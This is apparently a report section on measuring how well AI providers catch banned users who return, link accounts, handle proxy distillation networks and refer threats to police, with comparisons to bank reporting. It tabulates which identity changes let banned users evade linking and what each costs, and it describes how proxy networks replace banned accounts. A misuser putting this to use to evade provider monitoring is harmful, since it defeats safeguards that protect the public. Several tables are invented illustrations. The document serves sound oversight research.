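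The case involved a consumer product, but an API customer can return in the same way. OpenAI's account linking missed at least one person in a category where a miss can be disastrous. The case also suggests that OpenAI already held enough information to find the second account once it knew whom to look for. If so, the company may have had more trouble matching its records than collecting them.

The Tumbler Ridge case is very weak evidence of how often the linking fails. If a provider misses only 1% of the dangerous users who return, and 100 of them return, there is a 63% chance that it misses at least one. A provider that misses 90% would almost certainly miss at least one too, so either could have a case like this. OpenAI has not said how many users it bans for violence or how many of them it catches coming back. The public is also far more likely to hear about a returning user who kills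 people than about one whom the provider stopped, or one it missed who harmed nobody.

Outsiders can't tell how many safeguards failed. The second account may have contained obvious warning signs that ordinary monitoring missed, or nothing that would have justified a flag without knowledge of the first account. The conversations remain secret, and Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia asked for them and OpenAI refused. O’Leary's letter also doesn't give the second account's opening date, so outsiders can't calculate how long it lasted.

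Banned OpenAI users may have found it easy to return. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that one of the victims' lawsuits cites an OpenAI help article about deactivated accounts that explained how to register again "immediately" with a different email address. No court has tested the claim. In a later version of the article, OpenAI directs banned users to an appeal form and does not give this advice. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* suggests using a different address or an email alias, but it is written for people who deleted their own accounts.

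### Sending testers back after a ban

The return rates of Provider A and Provider B would be comparable if each provider also measured the share of returns it links to banned accounts and divided its observed rate by that share. Provider A links 25% of returns and Provider B links 75%, so the correction rightly gives both the same rate (10% / 25% = 40% and 30% / 75% = 40%).

If a provider sometimes links innocent newcomers to banned users, it has to correct for those links too. It can use the same formula that corrects for an AI reviewer's mistakes, where r is the share of true returns that the provider links to the banned user, and f is the share of non-returning banned users that it wrongly links to a new account.

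Testers can use seeded accounts to estimate r. A tester misuses the service until the provider bans the account, then returns and continues the misuse. Testers should vary how hard they try to hide, because real users do too. The results below are invented.

| What the tester changes | Returns linked within 30 days | Median lifetime of new account | Cost of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 20 of 20 | 1 hour | Nothing, 5 minutes |
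| Email, phone number and payment card | 14 of 20 | 3 days | $15, 1 hour |
| All of these, plus device and network | 5 of 20 | More than 30 days | $250, 1 day |

The lifetime of a returning user's new account is a more useful measure than the return rate alone. A provider has less to worry about if nearly all its banned users come back but last an hour each time than if 10% come back and stay for months. Like the average time to closure, this measure is misleading if it leaves out accounts the provider never recognises, so it is best measured with seeded returns.

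The costs in the last column show how much of an obstacle a ban is. Someone who wants a month of access could spend $150 on ten accounts from the middle row, each lasting three days, or $250 on hiding properly. Getting caught repeatedly is cheaper, so this provider would gain more by blocking the middle row's method than by improving detection of the most careful users. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues adds the time lost to each ban to an attacker's total.

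Registration rules affect how much it costs a banned user to return. At OpenAI, one phone number can verify the first API key for up to three accounts, and deleting an account does not reset the limit. A network of 20,000 API accounts would therefore need about 6,700 numbers. A single banned customer might be able to reuse the old number, unless OpenAI blocks it.

A provider can also report the share of new bans that it links to earlier ones. If it links 120 of 500 new bans, and tests show that it recognises 60% of returning users, then about 200, or 40%, probably involve people it had banned before. This share is a good measure of how much of the provider's work goes into removing the same people again. It doesn't estimate how many people come back, because it leaves out returning users whom the monitor never caught a second time.

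Small tests leave all these corrections uncertain. If a provider links 14 of 20 seeded returns, the 95% confidence interval for its linking rate runs from 48% to 85%. A reported repeat-offender rate of 28% would correspond to a true rate between 33% and 58%. If real users hide more carefully than the testers, the corrected rate will still be too low.

### Links to innocent people

Banks also need to know which accounts belong together. Their main method is entity resolution, which uses software to match records that refer to the same person or company. The Wolfsberg Group recommends combining it with a network of links between customers, their transactions, the companies they own and outside data. The network would include device identifiers and IP addresses where that is proportionate to the risk.

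An AI provider can look for returning banned users by comparing accounts' payment cards, phone numbers, devices, internet addresses, and the style or timing of their requests. Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. Two accounts that use the same card are probably connected, but thousands of unrelated students may share a university's internet address.

A provider that makes enough comparisons will wrongly link many new accounts to banned users, even if it requires strong evidence for each link. Suppose it checks 1 million new accounts against 1,000 banned users, which makes a billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million looks like a match, the provider gets about 1,000 false links. If 400 of the banned users return and the provider correctly links 300 of them, only 300 of its 1,300 links, or about 23%, are right.

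Linking accounts through a chain becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. For example, account A might share a card with account B, which shares a device with account C. If each link has a 90% chance of connecting two accounts held by the same person, the chance that all five links in a chain do so is only 59%.

OpenAI may have banned some ChatGPT users by mistake in November 2026. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI had closed many accounts without warning, including some that cost $200 a month. The reports came mostly from people who had shared cards or devices, registered accounts in bulk, used proxies or resold API credit. But many users said they had followed the rules and that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. According to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), OpenAI did not publish the number of bans or a specific explanation.

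The complaints are weak evidence about how many mistakes OpenAI made, since a reseller has reason to describe their own use as normal. Still, a family sharing one computer or colleagues sharing one company card would leave the same traces that a linking system looks for. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that around November 2, OpenAI had also begun to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or card. Such a limit makes it harder to run many accounts, but it also affects families who share a computer.

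Mistaken bans can be harmful even when the provider corrects them. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over some reverse engineering. OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

A provider could limit the damage by treating a link to a banned account as a reason to investigate, and banning the new account only if it also breaks the rules or the evidence of common ownership is very strong. This gives real repeat offenders slightly more time, which seems a good trade for most spam. For someone banned over a planned attack, the provider could restrict the new account immediately and have a person check the link the same day.

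A provider should publish how many accounts it banned solely because they were linked to a banned user, and have reviewers check a random sample of them. It could achieve a low repeat-offender rate by banning everyone who once shared a device with a banned user, but some of those people may have done nothing wrong.

### Networks that replace their accounts

The repeat-offender rate becomes almost meaningless when one operator controls thousands of accounts. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people with one account each, and 400 of them return. It also bans 9,000 accounts belonging to one spam network, which replaces them all. The repeat-offender rate is then 94% by account (9,400 of 10,000) but 40% by operator (401 of 1,001). The first figure mostly reflects the network's behavior, while in the second the network counts the same as one person.

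In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The accounts equal only about 0.2% of the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, too few to notice in the ban total.

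| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

The number of accounts a user holds is a poor guide to how much of the activity is theirs. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, presumably fewer than 1,000 and so under 5% of the total, but made about a fifth of the exchanges.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. These services spread traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

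"Operator" is hard to define when an AI company misuses a model through a proxy service that also has unrelated customers. If Anthropic bans the proxy's accounts and the proxy opens new ones, the proxy is the repeat offender, but the AI company may have moved to another proxy. Some of the unrelated customers may only have wanted a chatbot that isn't sold in their country. A provider should therefore count the service that controls the accounts separately from the customer who directs the misuse.

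Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case it also saw shared payment methods and closely coordinated timing. The prompts were another clue, because tens of thousands of near-copies of a harmless-looking request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic says it is highly confident in naming the three companies, partly because other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Independent confirmation would be valuable, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls.

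Providers often cannot name the operator behind a group of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that appeared to support the interests of China's Communist Party, but the company could not establish exactly which institution the operators belonged to. One office or several contractors might run such a group. If a provider splits one operator's accounts into five groups, it overcounts operators and counts some repeat offenders as new. Providers should report how they group accounts and how confident they are in the grouping.

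For a large network, the best measure is probably how much service the operator still gets. Suppose a network uses 1,000 accounts equally, and the provider bans 900 of them. If the network replaces them after two days, it loses 0.9 × 2 / 30, or 6%, of its usual traffic that month, even though the provider's ban count rises by 900.

Operators like MiniMax can adapt quickly. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't report how much traffic each company could still send after being banned, which would be the most useful figure for judging the bans.

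### What identity checks change

Some OpenAI users must verify their identity or age, and may lose their accounts if they don't. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

An identity check can raise the reported repeat-offender rate even when it reduces the number of banned users who return. Returning becomes harder because a banned user needs somebody else's documents instead of a new email address. But the provider can also detect more of the returns that still happen, because the same passport can connect two accounts that share nothing else. Suppose that before the checks, 400 of 1,000 banned users return and the provider links 25% of them to their old accounts, for a reported rate of 10%. If only 200 return after the checks but the provider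 links 90% of them, the reported rate rises to 18%.

Banks have checked identities for decades and still have trouble with money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts, sometimes without understanding what they are doing. A mule's documents are genuine, so the mule passes the identity check. The bank has to notice the pattern of payments, and after it closes the account, the criminals can recruit another mule. A count of closed mule accounts therefore doesn't show whether the criminals have stopped, and a count of banned API accounts has the same weakness.

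People can also rent out or sell verified API accounts. The provider can ban the seller by name, but the buyer remains unknown and can buy another account. Recording sellers and buyers separately would at least prevent a student who sold one account from being counted as having written the ransomware that the buyer made with it.

Everyone who verifies their identity gives up some privacy, and almost all of them are innocent. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user describes submitting a valid ID and being refused without explanation. The user argues that OpenAI collected more sensitive information than it needed. This is one person's account, but the objection is reasonable. If a company stores copies of millions of passports to recognise a few thousand banned users, a data theft could do serious harm.

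A provider could require the identity check only for the models or volumes of use that make serious harm possible. It could then delete the images and, for banned users only, keep a version of the document number scrambled with a secret key. This would let the provider recognise the same document again, but not a person who comes back with a different one.

### Where banned users go instead

Some banned users will not return to the provider but will continue their misuse elsewhere. The next table extends the identity-check example with invented figures for what happens to all 1,000 users.

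| After the ban | Before identity checks | With identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the same provider | 400 | 200 |
| Move to another provider | 200 | 330 |
| Move to an open model | 100 | 130 |
| Stop misusing AI | 300 | 340 |

Returns by banned users fall by half, but the number of people who still misuse AI falls only from 700 to 660. The provider's own records would show only the drop in returns.

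The copying campaigns show that serious operators already use more than one provider. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. DeepSeek also appears in Anthropic's disclosure. It may have used both services all along, so this isn't necessarily displacement.

To measure how much banned users shift their activity to another provider, two providers would have to compare records from before and after a ban. Suppose one provider bans 1,000 users, and three months later 300 of them have accounts with the second provider. If 250 of those users already had their accounts before the ban, at most 50 opened one because of it. The 250 may still have moved more of their work to the second provider, so the comparison should include how much they used each service.

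Such a comparison cannot cover people's use of open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a provider seeing the requests. Anthropic warns that models copied from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards and could spread freely if their makers release them. A network that succeeds in copying Claude could therefore give other banned users a model to switch to.

A ban still hinders attackers who move elsewhere if the alternative is less capable or takes time to set up. The size of the setback depends on the task. An open model may be adequate for writing phishing emails, even if it is much worse than the commercial model at finding flaws in a hospital's network.

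Anthropic already shares technical indicators of copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing the identities of banned individuals would make it easier to measure and prevent displacement to other providers, but it would also spread errors between companies. If one provider wrongly linked a developer to a criminal, the developer could lose access to all of them and would have to find out which company made the error before appealing.

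## Whether reports to the authorities lead to anything

A provider can close a misuser's account, but only the authorities can search a home or make an arrest. In the most serious cases, the value of monitoring depends partly on what the police do with the provider's report, and AI companies have published very little about that. US banks have reported on their customers for decades under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and there is still no agreement on how much good those reports do.

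### Useful 4% of the time, or 94%

A low estimate comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of the lobby group's member banks. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among the banks that recorded how often law enforcement followed up with questions, the median was 4% of SARs.

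If that rate held for all 19 banks, about 25,600 SARs led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work, or about $94,000 per inquiry. That figure overstates the cost because the money also paid for 5.2 million reports of large cash transactions and for other compliance work.

An inquiry is an imperfect sign that a report was useful. An investigator may find everything they need in the SAR and never call the bank, or may call and then drop the case. The survey also took place only a year after the activity it covers, so it probably missed some later inquiries.

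The investigators' own figures are very different. IRS Criminal Investigation, the US tax authority's financial crime branch, checked 94% of its cases against bank reports last year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). In nearly 80% of its investigations, suspicious activity reports (SARs) had some connection to the main subject.

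The 94% measures how often agents search the database, which they might do in every case even if they rarely learned anything from it. The 80% is better evidence, but it includes cases in which the SAR added nothing new. It may also include some in which the bank filed only because investigators had already asked about the customer. The agency attributes a 98% conviction rate to its use of bank reports, but without the rate for cases that didn't use them, nobody can tell whether the reports contributed.

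The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from US government statistics. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) points out that only 11.7% of the tax agency's investigations began with a SAR, and 9.2% with a report of a large cash transaction. Financial institutions filed 28.7 million reports of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, and Anthony estimates that these started only about 275 investigations.

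That estimate is too low even on Anthony's own numbers. He assumes 2,631 investigations, so the 11.7% that began with a SAR would be 308 and the 9.2% that began with a cash report would be 242. His 275 appears to be the average of the two. The total should be between 308, if every investigation that began with a cash report also began with a SAR, and 550, if none did. Even 550 would be one investigation for every 52,000 reports.

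But Anthony compares reports to the whole government with the investigations of a single agency. The FBI alone arrested 5,957 people with some tie to bank reports, or one for every 4,800 reports. Anthony mentions this figure but fairly objects that "tied to" doesn't mean a report started the case.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | SARs that led to an inquiry (median bank) | SARs that the surveyed banks filed |
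| 94% | Cases that agents checked against bank reports | The tax agency's cases |
| Nearly 80% | Investigations whose main subject had a link to a SAR | The tax agency's investigations |
| 11.7% | Investigations that began with a SAR | The tax agency's investigations |
| 0.02% | FBI arrests with a tie to a bank report | All bank reports |

These figures can all be right, because some are shares of reports and others are shares of investigations. In a hypothetical country, banks file 1 million reports a year and the police open 2,500 investigations, 2,000 of which use bank reports, with an average of five reports each.

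share of investigations that use reports = 2,000 / 2,500 = 80%

share of reports that investigators use = 2,000 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 1%

If the banks file another million worthless reports, the first share, which divides by investigations, stays at 80%, so it can't reveal over-reporting. The second share, which divides by reports, falls to 0.5%. But it would fall just as far if the extra million reports were as good as the first million, because a fixed number of detectives can use only so many.

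Each organisation has an interest in the figure it prefers. The Bank Policy Institute, like the Wolfsberg Group, represents banks, which pay to produce the reports. The tax agency gets them free and wants to keep receiving them. Cato opposes the system on constitutional grounds, and Anthony argues that investigators should need a warrant for this information.

Anthony is right that the share of investigations that began with a report is the best of these measures for judging what monitoring adds, because the police might never have noticed those crimes otherwise. It still misses some of the benefit, since a SAR that arrives halfway through a case may reveal a second account or an accomplice. The 11.7% is compatible with a survey in which more than 85% of respondents said that bank reports had helped in ways such as identifying new leads, though Anthony sees a contradiction. An investigator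 who has had one good lead from a SAR in ten years could truthfully say that reports had helped.

### Reports that nobody opens

Most bank reports don't involve any suspicion. A US bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's online portal to access about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million reports that financial institutions filed from 2014 through 2023.

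Some agencies keep copies of the reports in their own systems, and the portal figure doesn't count use of those copies. GAO therefore counted use in either place during 2023 and found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year. An opened report is not necessarily useful, so both figures are closer to an upper limit on the share of reports that were useful than to an estimate of it.

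The US Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Doing so would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. The police would lose little if they mostly open reports about very large sums, but they would lose about 90% of the reports they now use if they open them regardless of the amount. GAO sensibly asks FinCEN to study which reports go unused before deciding what to cut.

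Unused reports may also deter crime, since a drug dealer who knows about the rule may avoid depositing cash. Screening against sanctions lists may have a similar effect. The banks in the 2018 survey had more than 915 people working on US sanctions compliance, at a cost of about $173 million. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. The rate may be this low because people on the lists stay away from these banks, but it could be just as low if the screening deterred nobody.

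Banks can't learn much from the police about which reports helped. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use bank reports or whether the reports affect case outcomes. FinCEN therefore can't give banks comprehensive feedback. GAO recommended that the Department of Justice include this information in its efforts to improve data collection, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. In its 2024 report, GAO asked FinCEN to set goals and measures for the usefulness of cash reports. FinCEN agreed and began work on a contract for a possible survey, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

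### A rule about effectiveness

The US Treasury now wants to judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness. Its bureau FinCEN (2026) published a proposed rule on April 10 and took public comments until June 9. The bureau says it aims for programmes that lead to better outcomes for banks, law enforcement and national security agencies.

FinCEN had already raised this idea in September 2020, when it asked whether to define an effective programme partly as one that gives the authorities information with "a high degree of usefulness". Congress overhauled the law a few months later, with one aim being more routine feedback between banks, regulators and the police. FinCEN proposed new programme rules in 2024 and again in 2026.

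The proposed rule would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN says this would shift programmes away from a "check-the-box" exercise and focus them on "highly useful information about the most serious threats". Once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it. They would also have to consult FinCEN first.

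This could reduce defensive filing, because a bank would have less to fear from a single missed report. But the standard for effectiveness is still mostly about how the bank designs its program. The bank would need risk-based policies and controls "reasonably designed" to ensure compliance, which it could have without knowing whether its reports ever helped an investigator. A regulator can't easily test for usefulness either, as long as the police don't record which reports they use.

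AI providers are better placed than banks to find out whether their reports lead to anything, at least for reports of threats of violence. They still make few enough of these reports that they could ask the police about each one.

### What child-safety reports count

AI companies send most of their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes reports of child sexual abuse material to law enforcement. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079.

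OpenAI's total is more than eight times as large, but this doesn't show that its monitoring is better or that its users are more prone to misuse, because ChatGPT has far more users than Claude and the two companies' products differ in what people can upload or create. Anthropic's total may also leave out customers who use Claude through a cloud company.

The number of reports can also exceed the number of offenders. OpenAI explains in its report for early 2025 that it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplementary reports. If one user uploads 500 images, one company might send a single report and another might send 500. OpenAI's 126,597 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, about one each, so a user who uploads many images may well account for many reports.

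Anthropic's breakdown by detection method is more useful than either total.

| How Anthropic found the material | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Not explained | 254 | 2% |

The last row is the difference between Anthropic's total and the sum of its three categories. Known images are easy to find because software can compare a file's digital fingerprint with those in a database. A match is strong evidence about the image, but investigators may have identified the child years ago. New material is harder to detect, but a report about it could lead the police to a child who is still in danger. A company that sent 2,000 reports of new material might therefore do more good than one that sent 100,000 matches with known images. Neither company says how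 many of its reports led to an investigation.

Requests for user data give some indication of whether the authorities follow up on reports. OpenAI says it received 309 requests from the authorities in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Even if every request in 2026 had been a follow-up to a different child-safety report from the same half-year, only 0.6% of those reports would have led to a request. That is much lower than the banks' 4%, but the police may not need anything more from OpenAI. The original report may identify the user, and an internet provider may be able to supply the address.

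OpenAI could calculate a real follow-up rate by matching the requests to its own reports:

follow-up rate = reports that later drew a request / all reports

A low rate would be hard to interpret, for the same reasons as with banks, but a difference between categories would be more informative. If the police asked about 20% of reports of new material and 0.2% of matches with known images, OpenAI would learn which reports to improve first.

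### When a threat goes to the police

Threats of violence produce far fewer referrals. OpenAI made more than 200 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the number compared with earlier quarters.

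OpenAI linked to two news stories as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

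The case shows that a referral can pass through two countries and reach officers who act on it. Nobody knows whether the farmer would have carried out a murder, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI prevented one. The dates imply that his detention began around June 20. OpenAI's referral must have come before that, so it can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other story is about cyberstalking in Florida.

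The number of referrals depends heavily on OpenAI's threshold. In 2025, OpenAI said that reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Since April 2026, OpenAI has described its test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria are flexible, so the user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time. Staff investigate the more serious cases in depth and sometimes consult mental health and behavioural experts.

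This flexibility makes sense after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had decided months earlier that the shooter's account didn't meet its threshold for referral. But it also makes referral counts harder to compare over time. If reviewers begin to refer people who only hint at a plan, referrals could double even if the number of dangerous users stays the same.

A provider could record what happened after each referral: whether it reached an officer, whether the police already knew the person, what they did, and whether they judged the threat to be real. At 200 referrals a quarter, one employee could do this with a few phone calls a day. Some agencies would refuse to answer, so the provider should also report the share of missing answers. Cases the police closed without action would need their own category, because the officer may have found that the threat was empty or may never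 have investigated it.

OpenAI's 200 referrals concern ChatGPT. Referrals about API traffic face an additional obstacle, because the AI provider may have only a scrambled identifier for the user. If a student using a tutoring app writes about attacking a school, the police may have to ask the company that runs the app for the student's name, which takes time and works only if the company keeps it. A provider should therefore record separately how many of its API referrals allowed the police to identify a person.

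### Hundreds of bans and no referrals

OpenAI has apparently banned many users over questions about biological weapons and poisons without telling the authorities. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. According to the newspaper's sources, experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

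Pearl dates these exchanges to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onward, so "hundreds" might cover three months or a year. Both outlets say that OpenAI closed the accounts and did not notify the authorities. The Decoder adds that US companies have no legal duty to report such cases. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers these questions to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger.

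If the answers in these cases were as good as the experts thought, closing the accounts would mainly have prevented further help, and only the authorities could have checked whether anyone was buying ingredients. The cases would still look like successes in a count of bans.

Still, OpenAI may have been right not to refer most of these people. Novelists, students and people who have just watched a crime drama also ask about poisons. If three of 300 users were serious, referring everyone would have brought 297 harmless people to the attention of the police. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police would respond. Sending armed officers to 297 homes would be disastrous, but a specialist unit could check the names against its existing records in an afternoon.

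OpenAI also has less information than the police for judging whether a threat is credible. It can read the conversation, but it can't see whether the user has a conviction for poisoning or recently bought castor beans. The company could test its judgment by giving investigators a sample of cases below its threshold, as banks do to test their alert thresholds. This would intrude on users' privacy, so the sample should be small and limited to the most dangerous subjects, and OpenAI should withhold names unless an investigator finds a reason to ask for one.

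In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Blocking the research on Claude is a real result, but the people involved may have continued with another model or with textbooks.

### Why companies may report too much

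A company that fails to report a future killer can face lawsuits and terrible publicity, but if it reports a harmless user, most of the burden falls on that user and the police. AI providers therefore have the same reason as banks to report defensively.

In a simple model, a provider thinks that a user has a chance p of carrying out an attack. An attack by someone it didn't report would cost the company L, and reporting a harmless person costs it C. Reporting is then the cheaper choice if

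p > C / (C + L)

With C = $1,000 and L = $10 million, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. If it also had to pay $49,000 for police time and the distress to an innocent person, the cut-off would rise to 1 in 200. Because the company doesn't bear those costs, it would report people at a cut-off 50 times lower.

In the model, companies can also file too few reports. An attack harms its victims far more than it harms the AI company, and a company that expects no lawsuit has little reason to report at all. The poison cases might be an example. Lawsuits over a public shooting could lead a company to report too many users who write violent fantasies and still too few who ask about nerve agents.

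Over-reporting can reduce the number of dangerous people the police investigate. In the next table, a police unit has time to investigate 200 referrals a quarter and picks them at random if it receives more.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 20 | 25 |
| Referrals that the police investigate | 200 | 200 |
| Dangerous people they investigate | 20 | 2 or 3 |

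The provider finds five more dangerous people with the loose threshold, but the police miss almost all of them. A good ranking would solve most of this problem. If the provider marked its 200 strongest cases, the police could begin with those and still have the other 1,800 on file. But a provider that reports defensively has a reason not to rank its cases, because a low rank would look bad in court if the person later killed someone.

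Users with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with ChatGPT if they expected a visit from the police, and ChatGPT could then no longer direct them to help. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and it would not appear in any count of referrals.

### Losses per dollar spent

Card companies have a measure of outcomes that avoids many of these problems:

fraud rate = money lost to fraud / all money spent by card

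In an invented example, cardholders spend $100 billion and lose $70 million of it to fraud, a rate of 0.07%, or 7 cents per $100. Filing more reports or closing more accounts doesn't lower the rate unless less money is stolen. The rate includes fraud that the bank's software missed, as long as victims complain, and it adjusts for growth in card use.

The fraud rate can still mislead. A bank could lower it by declining every unusual purchase, so it should also publish how many legitimate payments it refuses. The rate may also fall because criminals move to another bank, or because they persuade customers to send the money themselves, which the bank might not count as card fraud.

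The nearest equivalent for AI is theft of API keys. A provider knows how much it bills and how much of that its customers dispute as charges from stolen keys. If customers successfully dispute $2 million of $4 billion in API charges, the rate is 0.05%. The provider could publish this rate without collecting any new information about anyone.

For scams, the denominator is easy to measure, but the numerator is very hard to measure because victims rarely know which model wrote the messages. Even when a provider links a scam to an account, the gang might have stolen nearly as much with messages it wrote itself. A bank and an AI provider could together estimate part of the loss by matching reimbursed victims' messages to the provider's logs.

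For weapons capable of mass killing, no such rate can be calculated because attacks are so rare. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model therefore predicts the number of attacks, but it is hardly possible to test the prediction against real outcomes. If misuse of a model would cause an average of 0.5 successful attacks a year, there is a 61% chance of a year without any. If better monitoring halves the average to 0.25, the chance rises to 78%. A year without an attack is the most likely result in both cases, so it is almost no evidence that the monitoring worked.

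## How a provider could publish these measures so that outsiders can check them

A provider could fit the main measures on one page. The table below is a sample report, with invented numbers, from an imaginary provider with 1 million API accounts and 50 million consumer chat accounts. The report covers misuse that began between January and June 2026. The provider publishes it in November because it follows each account for 90 days and then has to review its samples.

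| | API: scams | API: cyberattacks | API: biological weapons | Chat: scams | Chat: cyberattacks | Chat: biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (traffic the monitor can see) | 70% | 85% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Accounts banned | 12,000 | 1,500 | 40 | 200,000 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Precision of bans on blind re-review | 90% (87–93%) | 80% (76–84%) | 70% (all reviewed) | 94% (91–96%) | 70% (65–74%) | 50% (all reviewed) |
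| Misusing accounts missed (estimate) | 5,400 | 800 | At most 300 | 62,000 | 4,200 | At most 1,500 |
| Recall | 67% (57–75%) | 60% (40–75%) | At least 9% | 75% (70–79%) | 50% (38–63%) | At least 9% |
| Test accounts banned | 34 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 35 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 17 of 20 |
| Misusers stopped within 1 day / 30 days | 45% / 63% | 50% / 58% | 60% / 90% (tests only) | 30% / 70% | 15% / 45% | 40% / 85% (tests only) |
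| Harmful answers per misuser in the first 30 days | 900 | 40 | 3 (tests only) | 25 | 12 | 2 (tests only) |
| Median life of a tester's next account after a ban | 2 days | 25 days | 6 days | 3 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Referrals to the authorities (acted on / no reply) | 25 (8 / 12) | 40 (15 / 10) | 10 (4 / 3) | 90 (20 / 50) | 30 (9 / 12) | 60 (10 / 20) |

Brackets after percentages contain 95% intervals. Recall here is the share of misusing accounts that the provider banned within 90 days. The rows on speed and harmful answers include the accounts the provider never caught.

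Readers can check some of the arithmetic. Of the 12,000 bans for API scams, 90% were correct, or 10,800 accounts. Adding the 5,400 missed accounts gives 16,200 scam accounts, of which the provider caught 67%. That rate applies only to the 70% of traffic the monitor covers, so if scammers are spread evenly across all traffic, the provider catches about 47% of them overall.

The figures for biological weapons are much less certain. Reviewers read 10,000 unflagged API accounts and found no such misuse, but there could still be 300 cases among a million accounts, so the provider can't rule out a recall as low as 9%. The test accounts give a more useful result, but only for the kinds of misuse that the testers imitated.

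On the API, the provider stops half of cyberattack misusers within a day, compared with 15% on the chat product, but testers who came back after a ban kept their next account for a median of 25 days. Together, these figures suggest that the monitor relies on something people can easily change after a ban, such as their phrasing or payment card. Readers need both figures because the first alone would make the monitor look excellent, while the second alone might lead them to ask for more reviewers, which would do little good because the provider already bans first-time offenders quickly. The chat product's monitoring is slow to catch people the first time but good at recognising them when they return, so the API team could start by finding out how it does that.

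The provider should also describe the few most serious cases in each half-year, including when the first violation occurred and who discovered it. Readers could then see what kind of harm the percentages refer to.

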